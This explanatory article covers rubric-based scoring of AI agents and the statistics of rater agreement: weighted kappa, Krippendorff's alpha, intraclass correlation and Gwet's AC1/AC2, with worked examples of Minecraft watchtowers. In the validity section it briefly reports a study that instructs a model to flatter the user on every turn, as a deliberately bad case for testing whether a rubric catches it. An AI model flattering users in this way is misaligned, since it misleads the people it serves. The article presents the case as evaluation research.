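# Scoring Open-Ended Agent Performance on 1-to-5 Rubrics, and How Far Human Raters Agree

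## What a 1-to-5 rubric is and when agents are scored with one

A 1-to-5 rubric is a form for judging work that has no answer key. It names a few qualities of the work and describes five levels of achievement for each. A rater compares the work with the descriptions and picks the level that fits best. Teachers mark essays this way, and employers have rated staff on similar forms for about a century. Researchers now apply such forms to AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions in an environment such as a website or a game.

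An agent in a block-building game like Minecraft might be told to build a stone watchtower on a hill, then play a sentry at the foot of the tower in a ten-step scene with two other agents, who play a merchant and a rider. The script has the sentry challenge the merchant, search the cart, refuse a bribe at step five and, at step nine, light a signal fire because the rider has brought news of a raid. When the agent stops, there is a structure on the hill and the fire is burning, and someone has to judge how well the agent did both tasks.

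The evidence for that decision is the trace, the full record of what the agent did, as a log, a transcript or a video. *MineCEraft* (2026), a benchmark that casts language models as construction engineers in Minecraft, uses simple traces. A language model drafts a building plan, a coding component turns the plan into JavaScript commands, and the game environment logs each action. The researchers then parse the logs to recover, in order, every block the agent placed or removed. The sentry's scene would need a fuller trace, with at least the chat lines and preferably a video, because block coordinates don't show how a refusal came across.

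### What a program can check

A program can do part of the scoring for the watchtower. If the agent had a blueprint, the program compares the finished blocks with the planned ones. *CausalMACE* (2025), which has several agents cooperate on Minecraft tasks, measures completion as the number of correctly placed blocks divided by the number in the blueprint, so a 400-block tower with 360 blocks in the right place gets 0.9. It also measures how much the built and planned structures overlap when seen from a fixed set of viewpoints. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) points out that an all-stone blueprint requires only the right shape, while one with four materials also requires the right material in each spot.

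*MultiAgentBench* (2025) converts the percentage of correct blocks in a building to a five-point score. This is a coarser version of the percentage rather than a rubric score, because nobody compares the building with a description of a good one.

A design can also depart from its reference and still have good proportions and a coherent form, while one that roughly resembles the reference may have neither. For that reason, *LMBuild* (2026), a benchmark of buildable structures, uses no programmatic check for aesthetics. Its judges see only plain grey renderings, without the reference object, and the researchers calibrate the judges' scores to a human rating scale.

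*BrickBench* (2026) divides the scoring in a similar way for the brick models that agents design. A program checks that an assembly meets the parts requirement, that no bricks collide and that it stands up. For design quality, a vision-language model (one that takes in images as well as text) compares assemblies two at a time, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. Pairwise comparison is an alternative to a rubric, and arguably an easier judgment to make. But it only ranks agents relative to each other, so one of the eleven agents in the benchmark would come first even if they all designed badly.

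A program can check less of the scene. It can confirm that the sentry lit the fire after the rider arrived, and that the word "no" appears somewhere around step five. Deciding whether the refusal was convincing, or whether a reworded line still follows the script, takes judgment. A language model can attempt both judgments, but it is then doing a human rater's job, so its scores need the same scrutiny as a person's.

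Some evaluations use both programs and people to mark answers. In *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026), a program marks tasks such as recalling a string of digits, while two people independently mark each open-ended verbal answer without knowing which model wrote it. They give 2 for a complete and suitably abstract answer, 1 for a partly correct or overly concrete one, and 0 for an answer that is wrong, irrelevant or missing.

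Another option is to break the work into yes-or-no items. *MKA* (2026), which tests agents on professional tasks, does this, and its three human raters were unanimous on 99.7% of the items. A graded scale is unlikely to match that, so a pass/fail list is probably better when a quality depends on facts, such as whether a tower has a ladder. Five levels are worth the extra disagreement when the quality comes in degrees that a list of facts would miss, such as how natural an actor sounds when delivering the required lines.

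### The parts of the instrument

A rubric for the watchtower case would have three criteria, or qualities that raters score separately: how good the construction is, how natural the acting is, and how closely the scene follows its script. Each criterion has five levels, and each level has an anchor, a text or example that shows what work at that level is like. The rater is the person, or a model in that person's place, who studies the trace and assigns the levels. The anchors for construction quality might be:

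| Level | Anchor for construction quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | No recognisable tower |
| 2 | Recognisable as a tower, but a player cannot reach the top |
| 3 | A player can reach the top, but the walls have gaps or stray blocks |
| 4 | Walls complete and top within reach, but something blocks the view on one side |
| 5 | Walls complete, top within reach, clear view all round |

Raters score the criteria separately because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. This agent might build well but act badly, and a single score of 3 would hide both facts. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) makes the same argument about agents that handle workflows under a policy. It treats dealing with the task, respecting the policy and deciding correctly whether to commit to an action as distinct attributes, and one evaluator may track some of them much better than others.

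The quality of the scores can also vary by criterion. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), a model judge scored agents' work from 1 to 5 on several dimensions, including fidelity to a procedure, and three people rescored 100 pairs of outputs to check the judge's scores. The judge and the people agreed well on procedural fidelity but poorly on two other dimensions, so the study describes those two only qualitatively. The researchers could not have found this difference with a single overall score.

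### Where anchors came from

Rating scales are older than written anchors of this kind. *A Small Catalogue of Classical Rating Scales* (Shiina, 2021) traces them to before Francis Galton's early-1880s scale for the vividness of mental images. Around 1918 the psychologist W. D. Scott devised a "man-to-man" scale for rating US Army officers. For each trait, the rater picked the best and worst men in the group, an average man, and two more at the midpoints between them. These five men served as the anchors, and the rater compared everyone else with them. The method was cumbersome, and since each rater chose his own five, one rater's average man could have been another's best. The army's use of it declined quickly.

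Scott's company followed it around 1920 with the graphic rating scale, a line on which the rater makes a mark. An early handbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, describes a common form in which phrases beneath the line showed what certain points meant. The rater could mark any point on the line, and a stencil was later used to convert the mark into a number.

Other graphic scales had less helpful labels, with only numbers or a row of adjectives. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), decades of research found ratings on graphic scales unreliable, too generous and too bunched together, and many scholars blamed the lack of detailed definitions. In 1963, Smith and Kendall proposed the behaviourally anchored rating scale as a remedy. It replaces vague adjectives with examples of good and poor conduct, which groups of employees help to review before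 anyone uses the scale. This remedy had limits, and by around 1980 leading researchers were arguing that further work on rating errors would bring little and that the field should study how raters think. The National Research Council treats the rater and the scale as one inseparable instrument, because "people measure performance using scales".

Some rubrics for agents have gone back to vague labels. *LH-Bench* (2026) compares two rubrics for agents that turn design files into code. A language model wrote the first, with levels running from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Human experts wrote the second, which separates levels by events that anyone can find in the transcript, such as whether the agent created one file before another. Judges agreed with each other more when they used the second rubric, but it also had four criteria instead of eight, so better anchors may not fully explain the difference.

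### Order without distance

The levels of a rubric form an ordinal scale, meaning that their order is known but the distances between them are not. The term comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), whose classic example is the hardness of minerals. In the table above, the step from 2 to 3 turns a useless tower into a usable one, while the step from 4 to 5 clears the view on one side. Each step adds one point, but nothing about the towers makes the two improvements equal.

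An ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any relabelling that preserves the order, and Stevens asked which statistics survive such a change. The median does, but a change of labels can reverse which of two agents has the higher mean. If agent A builds three towers that score 2, 2 and 5, and agent B builds three that score 3, 3 and 2, A has the higher mean, 3.0 against 2.67. But if the step from 2 to 3 is really worth four times as much as any other, the five levels can be relabelled 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8. A's mean is then 4.0 and B's is 4.67, so B is ahead, though the towers and judgments haven't changed. B has the higher median under both labellings.

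Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, hold that a mean of ordinal scores is not meaningful and that researchers should report the median and the most frequent score. Stevens thought means on such scales went wrong to the extent that the steps were unequal, but he conceded that they often led to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in banning them. In the towers example, it took a very unequal step to reverse a gap of a third of a point, though a less unequal step could reverse a smaller gap.

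People often call any five-point scale a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert, who published his method in 1932. On a Likert item, respondents rate how far they agree with a statement such as "This tower is well built", from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers report attitudes, so two people who know all the same facts can answer differently without either being wrong. A rubric score is instead a claim about the tower itself. If a rater gives a 3 to a tower with no way up, a colleague can prove from the trace that the score is wrong. Level 3 in the table also describes a particular condition, a usable tower with faulty walls, whereas the middle of a Likert item is neutral.

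### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement between raters who score the same work is the degree to which their scores are identical, as Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) define it in *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*. They distinguish it from reliability, which is an instrument's ability to distinguish between the things it measures, expressed as the variability between those things divided by the total variability of the measurements. Validity is separate from both and concerns whether the scores reflect the quality that the rubric is supposed to capture.

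Suppose two raters score the same four towers. If one gives them 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the other gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, they never agree on a score, but they put the towers in the same order and the same distance apart. The second rater is just harsher, and whether that counts against reliability depends on which coefficient the researcher chooses. If both raters instead give every tower a 3, they agree perfectly, but their scores don't help distinguish good towers from bad ones.

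Now suppose both raters see only one screenshot of each tower, taken from the front. Both score the four towers 5, 4, 2 and 1. They agree completely and the scores separate the towers, so reliability looks excellent too. But the tower they scored 5 has an attractive front and no ladder or stairs, which makes it a 2 on the anchors. The plain tower they scored 2 has sound walls, a staircase and a view on three sides, and should have a 4. The raters scored only how the towers look from the front, and a third rater with the same screenshots would probably agree with them.

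Something similar happened in the Second World War. According to the National Research Council, US military psychologists selected bombardiers with a test because it predicted who would succeed in training. Several years into the war, a follow-up study found that the scores did not correlate with hitting the target.

Model judges can fail in the same way, since several of them may share a bias. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) warns that such judges "will agree on a useless signal". *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges across four domains, using some edits that left the quality under judgment intact and other, minimal edits that changed it. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts under the harmless edits, where a judge that always returned the same verdict would score perfectly, but only 0.319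 for changing their verdicts when the quality changed.

Validity is harder to check than agreement because there is often no reference standard to compare the scores with, as Geijer and colleagues observe of image quality. One way around this is to make test cases whose correct order is known in advance. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* does this by giving one model five different sets of instructions, one of which makes it flatter the user on every turn, and checking whether the rubric ranks the five versions as predicted. For the watchtower task, someone could easily build a tower with a grand front and no way up, mix it in with the agents' towers, and check whether the raters give it a 2.

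## How agreement between raters is calculated

Twenty agents each build the stone watchtower. Two raters, A and B, score every tower from 1 to 5 for construction quality without seeing each other's scores. The table shows how many towers received each pair of scores. For example, two towers received a 3 from A and a 4 from B.

| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | B gives 4 | B gives 5 | Total |
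|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A gives 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| A gives 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A gives 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A gives 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 20 |

### Matches and near-matches

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of towers whose two scores are identical. Those towers lie on the diagonal of the table and total 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11, so exact agreement is 11/20, or 55%. Within-one agreement also counts towers whose two scores are one level apart. This includes the other nine towers, so within-one agreement is 100%.

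Exact agreement can be calculated for any set of categories, but within-one agreement needs ordered levels. With three or more raters, a researcher can average either measure over all pairs of raters, or count only the items on which everyone agrees. Unanimity is usually much rarer than agreement between pairs. If three raters give an item 4, 4 and 5, one of the three pairs agrees exactly, but the panel isn't unanimous.

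Chance agreement inflates all of these figures. Two raters who each picked one of the five levels at random, with equal odds, would match on 20% of towers and come within one level on 52%. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, describes percentage agreement as a useful baseline but warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when most items belong in one category.

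### Cohen's kappa and its weighted form

Cohen's kappa, from 1960, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the proportion of exact agreement, and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance if each rater used each level as often as they actually did but assigned the scores without looking at the towers. Rater A scored 6 of 20 towers as 3, and rater B scored 5 of 20 as 3, so by chance both would give that score to 6/20 × 5/20 = 7.5% of the towers. Adding the chance agreement for all five levels gives Pₑ = 0.2225, so κ = (0.55 − 0.2225) / (1 − 0.2225) = 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

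Plain kappa suits two raters and unordered categories, such as the type of building in a picture. On a 1-to-5 rubric it wastes information, because a 4 against a 5 counts as heavily as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen added in 1968, makes larger gaps cost more:

weighted κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ

O is the share of items in each cell of the table, E is the share expected by chance, and w is the penalty for a disagreement between levels i and j. Quadratic weighted kappa sets w to (i − j)² / (K − 1)², where K is the number of levels. The divisor cancels out, so we can use the squared gaps between scores directly. The raters' scores differ by 1 on nine towers and match on the other eleven, so the average squared gap is 9/20 = 0.45. The average expected by chance is 2.95. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.45/2.95 = 0.85.

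Some researchers use linear weights instead, so the penalty for a disagreement is the gap between the two scores rather than the square of that gap. This gives a kappa of 0.67 for these towers. The same table can yield a kappa of 0.42, 0.67 or 0.85, and a reader who sees only the word "kappa" cannot tell which one the researchers calculated.

Quadratic weights suit two raters who use ordered levels, but they treat the levels as evenly spaced, so a disagreement between 2 and 3 counts as much as one between 4 and 5. With more than two raters, researchers often average the coefficient over all pairs. *SHOE* (2026), which proposes a metric for recognising how people in images interact with objects, does this for five annotators using a 0-to-4 scale. The average was 0.590, with individual pairs between 0.51 and 0.65.

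### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing scores, so it suits projects in which no rater sees every trace. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, a benchmark that compares AI-written peer reviews with human ones, chose it partly because the number of reviewers varies from paper to paper. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011), the general formula is:

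α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores for the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between scores drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. An item with m scores gives m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1) so that every score counts once. An item with a single score drops out because it forms no pairs.

The researcher must also decide how far apart two levels are. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Interval distance is the squared difference between the scores. Ordinal distance depends on how many scores lie between the two levels in the pooled data. For levels c and k, with c the lower, it is:

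δ² = (n at c + … + n at k − (n at c + n at k) / 2)²

In this formula, "n at c" is the number of times the raters used level c, and the dots stand for all the levels in between. The two raters of the towers produced 40 scores: six 1s, eight 2s, eleven 3s, eleven 4s and four 5s. The distance between levels 1 and 2 is 14 − 7 = 7, or 49 when squared. Between levels 3 and 4 it is 22 − 11 = 11, or 121 when squared. A disagreement between 3 and 4 counts more because more scores fall at those levels, so moving from one level to the other passes more scores in rank order.

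On this measure, the average squared distance is 37.7 between the two scores for the same tower and 258.7 between any two of the 40 scores. Ordinal alpha is therefore 1 − 37.7/258.7 = 0.85.

Ordinal distance bases the spacing between levels on how often the raters used each level, rather than assuming even spacing or taking it from the anchors. The same 3-against-4 disagreement can therefore count as larger in one batch of towers than in another.

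The choice of distance can change the result. In Krippendorff's example, four observers score 12 items, with 7 of the 48 scores missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 with ordinal distance and 0.849 with interval distance. Published labels for the distance are not always reliable. *SHOE* describes its alpha of 0.566 as ordinal, but the formula beside it uses the squared difference between scores, which is interval distance.

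### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats scores as numbers and estimates how much of their variance comes from real differences between the performances being rated. It is best suited to continuous measurements. Researchers also use it for five-level scores, which requires assuming that the levels are evenly spaced.

The calculation splits the variation in the scores into three mean squares. T measures how much the towers' average scores differ, R measures how much the raters' averages differ, and E measures what remains once the tower and rater averages are taken out. With k raters and n towers, the four common forms are:

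| | One rater's score | Average of k raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | ICC(3,1) = (T − E) / (T + (k − 1)E) | ICC(3,k) = (T − E) / T |
| Absolute agreement | ICC(2,1) = (T − E) / (T + (k − 1)E + k(R − E)/n) | ICC(2,k) = (T − E) / (T + (R − E)/n) |

For the 20 towers, T is 2.87 and E is 0.24, so ICC(3,1) is 0.85. ICC(3,k) is higher, at 0.92, because averaging the raters' scores cancels some of their individual errors. James also lists a one-way pair, ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k), for studies in which a different random set of raters scores each item. The forms that begin with 2 are for raters considered as a sample from a larger population, while those that begin with 3 are for conclusions about only the raters in the study.

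Consistency and absolute agreement differ when one rater is harsher than another. The two raters from the previous section gave four towers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 4, 3, 2, 1. Their ICC(3,1), which measures consistency, is 1 because it ignores a constant difference between raters. Their ICC(2,1), which measures absolute agreement, is 0.77. Researchers can use consistency if they only want to rank agents and the same raters score all of them, but they need absolute agreement if they want to know whether a tower deserves a 4. The single-rater form is the right one if each tower will get only one score in practice, however many raters took part in the reliability study.

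Papers sometimes confuse these measures. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), a study of document search, had three annotators use a six-point scale and reports an ICC(3,1) of 0.84 as a measure of "absolute consistency". Its formula measures consistency, so a constant difference between annotators wouldn't change the result. This probably didn't matter much here, since alpha does penalise such a difference and was still 0.81.

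Pearson's correlation forgives even more. Its formula, with a and b for the two raters' scores and bars for their averages, is:

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)²)

Pearson's correlation ignores severity, a rater's steady tendency to score lower than others do, because its formula subtracts each rater's own average. If B always scores one level below A, r is 1 although the two never give the same score. The formula also divides by each rater's spread, so a rater who gives three items 2, 3 and 4 correlates perfectly with one who gives them 1, 3 and 5. ICC(3,1) for that pair is only 0.80. A high correlation shows that two raters' scores rise and fall together, but not that a 3 from one means the same as a 3 from the other.

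### When all the towers are about equally good

In a second batch, 20 agents all build towers of middling quality, so A and B use only levels 3 and 4. Both raters give six towers a 3 and five towers a 4. A gives a 3 and B a 4 to five more towers, and A gives a 4 and B a 3 to the last four. There are again eleven exact matches and nine near-misses, but every chance-corrected coefficient falls sharply.

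| Measure | Data it suits | Varied towers | Similar towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | Any categories | 55% | 55% |
| Within-one agreement | Ordered levels | 100% | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered categories | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered levels | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Ordinal alpha | Any number of raters, ordered levels, gaps allowed | 0.85 | 0.12 |
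| ICC(3,1) | Numerical scores, one rater, consistency | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| ICC(3,k) | Numerical scores, average of the panel, consistency | 0.92 | 0.18 |

The average squared gap between the raters' scores is 0.45 in both batches. But the gap expected by chance falls from 2.95 in the first batch to 0.50 in the second, because two scores drawn at random from a pool of 3s and 4s differ by at most one point. Weighted kappa in the second batch is therefore 1 − 0.45/0.50 = 0.10. For plain kappa, chance agreement rises from 0.22 to 0.50, and the observed agreement of 0.55 is only slightly above that. In the ICC, E is 0.24 in both batches, while T falls from 2.87 to 0.29. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa because it pools the two raters' scores and corrects for the small sample.

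The low coefficients correctly reflect that knowing A's score hardly helps to predict B's. In the second batch, B gives a 3 to six of the eleven towers that A gives a 3, and a 4 to five of the nine that A gives a 4. These scores are therefore nearly useless for picking the better of two towers. The coefficients don't show whether the raters were careless or the towers were alike. To tell which, a reader needs the spread of the scores, and ideally the full table.

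A wider spread of scores can also raise kappa. If 20 poor towers score only 1 or 2 and 20 good ones score only 4 or 5, each batch with the same pattern of matches as the middling towers, weighted kappa is 0.10 within either batch but 0.91 for all 40 together. The raters can tell good towers from poor ones, but within each group they are close to guessing. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) notes, in comparing human experts with a model judge, that expected disagreement depends on the distribution of scores, so an overall alpha is not an average of the alphas for its parts. A team that includes one broken agent in a comparison may therefore report higher agreement without having better raters.

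Something like this seems to have happened in the user study of *LogiStory* (Meng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a system that turns a written story into a sequence of images. Thirty people judged sequences from eight methods, and alpha for aesthetic appeal, scored from 1 to 5, was 0.60. The researchers suspected that some methods produced pictures too similar to tell apart, so they recalculated alpha for only four methods, and it rose to 0.86. Alpha also rose for the other three criteria, from 0.78 to 0.90 for whether characters and objects kept the same appearance, from 0.82 to 0.94 for cause and effect, and from 0.70 to 0.84 for how easily people could follow the story.

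A narrow range is a plausible explanation, but the average scores only partly support it. For aesthetic appeal, the four methods in the subset averaged 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 4.2, a narrower spread than the 2.4 to 4.6 in the paper's full comparison. The individual stories may have differed more than the averages suggest, or people may have disagreed less about these four methods. Either way, 0.86 applies only to the chosen subset, so 0.60 is the better guide to how well people could judge all the methods.

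### One criterion with three very different figures

The choice of coefficient can make agreement on the same set of performances look poor or good. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) examined the scoring of short essays written by German students. One task asked for arguments about using personalised nudges to save energy. Two or three trained raters scored each of the 122 answers for coherence on a scale from 0 to 3. Alpha with interval distance was 0.302, while ICC(3,k) was 0.849. The raters were unanimous on 16.5% of the answers.

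Unanimity is the strictest of these measures, since a single rater who is one level out spoils it. The ICC is lenient for two reasons. It describes the average of the panel rather than one rater's score, and one can reverse that effect with a standard formula:

ICC(3,1) = ICC(3,k) / (k − (k − 1) × ICC(3,k))

With three raters, an ICC(3,k) of 0.849 for their average score corresponds to about 0.65 for a single rater. Most of the remaining gap between 0.65 and the alpha of 0.302 probably comes from some raters scoring more severely than others, which alpha counts as disagreement and ICC(3,k) ignores.

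Alpha and ICC(3,k) can differ widely when raters differ only in severity. In an extreme case, one rater gives every essay a 0 or a 1, a second gives a 1 or a 2, and a third gives a 2 or a 3. All three give their higher score to the same half of the essays. They are never unanimous, and alpha is slightly below zero because the three scores for an essay differ as much as scores drawn from the whole pool. ICC(3,k) is nevertheless a perfect 1. The real raters were less extreme, but Baumartz and colleagues found that one of them often agreed poorly with the others on this task. They interpreted the pattern across the tasks as systematic differences rather than random variation.

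The 0.849 may also be somewhat too high. The study reports a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, of 0.754 for the same criterion. Cronbach's alpha and ICC(3,k) are identical on complete data, so the two figures probably rest on different sets of answers, since the researchers calculated alpha only from answers with no missing scores. Based on 0.754, the figure for a single rater would be about 0.51.

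The relevant figure depends on how someone will use the scores. If the same three people score every essay and only the ranking counts, it is the ICC. If different essays go to different raters, differences in severity no longer cancel out, because an essay that the harsh rater doesn't score gets a higher average. This could have affected the scores here, since some answers had only two raters.

### When one level dominates

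In the same essay study, raters answered yes or no to whether each student had made a serious attempt at a task about a pilots' strike. They were unanimous on 93% of the answers, yet alpha was only 0.147. Researchers call this the prevalence paradox, or the kappa paradox. When nearly every item belongs in one category, a chance-corrected coefficient can be very low even though agreement is very high.

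If two raters each say yes to 90% of items at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Even perfect agreement is only 18 percentage points above chance, and a few disagreements can erase that difference. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 medical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or communities. The evaluators chose "individuals" in 161 of 171 judgments, and all three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.042.

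Zec and colleagues regard such values as misleading and recommend Gwet's AC1 instead. The statistician Kilem Gwet designed it to resist the paradox, and it came to 0.881 for the same judgments. On the overall quality of the trials, where the evaluators split more evenly between good and poor, kappa was 0.735 and AC1 was 0.750. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

Pₑ = Σ π(1 − π) / (K − 1)

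Here π is the average share of scores at each level. For ordered levels, Gwet offers AC2, which Geijer and colleagues describe as suitable for ordinal and interval scales and less sensitive than kappa to skewed data. AC2 gives partial credit for near-misses. With quadratic weights, each pair of scores earns 1 − (i − j)² / (K − 1)², Pₒ is the average credit, and the chance term becomes:

Pₑ = W × Σ π(1 − π) / (K(K − 1))

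W is the sum of the credits over all K² cells of the table.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to how AC1 estimates chance agreement. Gwet's derivation assumes that raters are certain about some items and choose at random on the rest, with each category equally likely. With two categories, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the proportion of ratings in one category. This is also the probability that two independent raters who use the categories at those rates will *disagree*. For the same observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one category becomes more common, even though chance agreement becomes more likely.

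In Vach and Gerke's starkest example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items. They must then agree on at least 80% of the items, and they reach that minimum when they never say no to the same item. At the minimum, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke note that other researchers have reported a similar property in AC2.

The towers show the problem on a 1-to-5 scale. With quadratic weights, AC2 is 0.90 for the varied towers and 0.95 for the similar ones, so it is higher for the batch where one rater's score barely predicts the other's. AC2 also depends on levels that no rater used, while ordinal alpha does not. If the researcher tells the software that the scale has only levels 3 and 4, AC2 for the same scores drops to 0.10.

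AC2 may still be useful. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could serve as a separate measure with its own standards for interpretation. If raters give nearly every tower a 4, a high AC2 correctly reflects that they rarely differ. But it offers little evidence that they would recognise a 2, and a low alpha is a sign that this evidence is missing. Publishing exact agreement and the full table beside either coefficient would show readers both facts. It would be better still to have the raters score some towers of clearly different quality.

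### Cut-offs and verbal labels

Papers that use alpha often apply two cut-offs from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Krippendorff advised researchers in that field to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) presents these cut-offs as a common rule of thumb, and evaluations of AI now apply them to rubric scores. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, for example, five model judges reached an ordinal alpha of 0.91 on a 0-to-10 rubric, and eight of the rubric's nine dimensions passed 0.80.

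The phrase "substantial agreement" comes from the statisticians J. R. Landis and G. G. Koch, who in 1977 divided the values of kappa into bands: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but thought them useful as a guideline.

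The labels have since spread to other coefficients. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), which introduces a software package, applies nearly the same bands to alpha but warns that the right threshold may depend on the context. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* calls both its alpha and its ICC "almost perfect". Geijer and colleagues consider the labels inappropriate for AC1, whose values are not comparable with kappa's. The bands can also conflict with Krippendorff's rule. An alpha of 0.65 is "substantial" by the bands but too low even for tentative conclusions by the rule.

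A label can convey little about agreement. For the 20 varied towers, agreement is "moderate" by plain kappa and "almost perfect" by quadratic weighted kappa. The sample is small, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the plain kappa of 0.42 runs from 0.14 to 0.70, or from "slight" to "substantial". For the middling towers, agreement falls to "slight" although the raters' scores are no further apart. No kappa cut-off can establish whether the scores are valid, as the front-view screenshots showed.

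Some judgments that people rely on fall well short of every cut-off. In the reviews that Żurawicki and colleagues analysed from two leading machine-learning conferences, ordinal alpha among human reviewers was 0.34 at ICLR and 0.24 at NeurIPS. Agreement this low is a reason not to trust any one reviewer's score very far, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were incompetent, because experts can reasonably differ about a paper's merit. James describes a proposal by Wong and colleagues to drop universal cut-offs for subjective tasks and instead compare a study's agreement with the agreement found when the same study is repeated. For the watchtowers, a second pair of raters would score the same 20 towers with the same anchors, to check whether they agree with each other about as well as A and B did.

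## Choosing the criteria and the number of levels

Before Raters A and B could score the watchtowers for construction quality on five levels, someone had to decide that construction was a single quality and that five levels suited it. Both decisions limit how well any two people can agree, and careful wording can't fully make up for a bad decision.

### One quality per criterion

A player may ask for a watchtower that is "sturdy and attractive", but using that phrase as a criterion makes raters judge two qualities with one score. Survey designers call such an item double-barrelled. Suppose two raters agree that a plain fortress deserves a 5 for sturdiness and a 1 for looks, a pretty ruin deserves a 1 and a 5, and an ordinary tower deserves a 3 for both. One rater averages the two qualities and gives every tower a 3. The other goes by the weaker quality and gives 1, 1 and 3. Their scores differ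 by two levels on two of the three towers, even though they agree on both qualities.

The remedy is to score sturdiness and attractiveness separately. "Sturdy" has no obvious meaning in Minecraft, because most blocks stay in place without support. If it means that the walls have no gaps and are two blocks thick, a program can check it, and the raters only have to judge attractiveness.

A criterion needs splitting if work could easily score high on one part and low on the other, and if someone would care about the difference. The construction anchors given earlier also combine several things (access, walls and view), but they put access first. A tower that nobody can climb gets at most a 2, however good its walls, so raters who agree on the facts have little room to weigh these things differently. The drawback is that a fine tower without a ladder gets the same 2 as a ruin without one.

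Splitting a rubric into separate dimensions can also produce misleading scores. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, evaluated ChatInvent, an agent that helps AstraZeneca's researchers design molecules and plan their synthesis. They defined structural clarity by presentation alone. One output contained only the error message from a failed run. It scored 0 on every other dimension, but the model judge still rated it clear. The judge applied the definition correctly, but averaging the dimensions would have given the agent credit for a failed run. A rubric can avoid this by having raters score clarity only when there is an answer to present.

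### One overall score or several

The same evaluation shows why separate scores are useful. A program checked ChatInvent's tool calls on 70 questions and found that it had called exactly the right tools on 63. The judge rated 33 of those 63 answers less than complete. The researchers learned which part of the system to repair by reading the judge's explanations, which showed that the agent often ran its tools correctly but left the results out of its reply, most often the path to the file that contained them.

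A single overall judgment can be useful too. *A review of instruments for assessing complex vocational competence* cites the view that assessors can judge complex work if they consider the performance as a whole rather than piece by piece. The sentry might deliver each line naturally and still be unconvincing as a guard because the lines together don't form a coherent character.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used data in which the same three experts had judged 250 model outputs in two ways. The experts gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 for following its instruction, and they answered yes or no to questions about the parts of the instruction. Huynh and colleagues compared the overall scores with the share of yes answers using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two methods order every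 pair of outputs the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely. Tau was about 0.53, which, if there were no ties, would mean the methods ordered roughly 77% of pairs the same way. The share of yes answers counts every part equally, while a person giving an overall score can decide that one part matters most.

Separate criteria also did not reliably bring a model judge closer to people. With GPT-4o as the judge, tau between the model and the experts was 0.54 for the overall score, 0.46 when the model answered each yes-or-no question in a separate call, and only 0.17 when it answered them all at once. Results for school essays were mixed. On one writing task, agreement was 0.44 for the overall score and between 0.39 and 0.46 for the separate criteria, scored together. On another task, agreement was 0.70 for the overall score, and only one of four separate criteria matched it.

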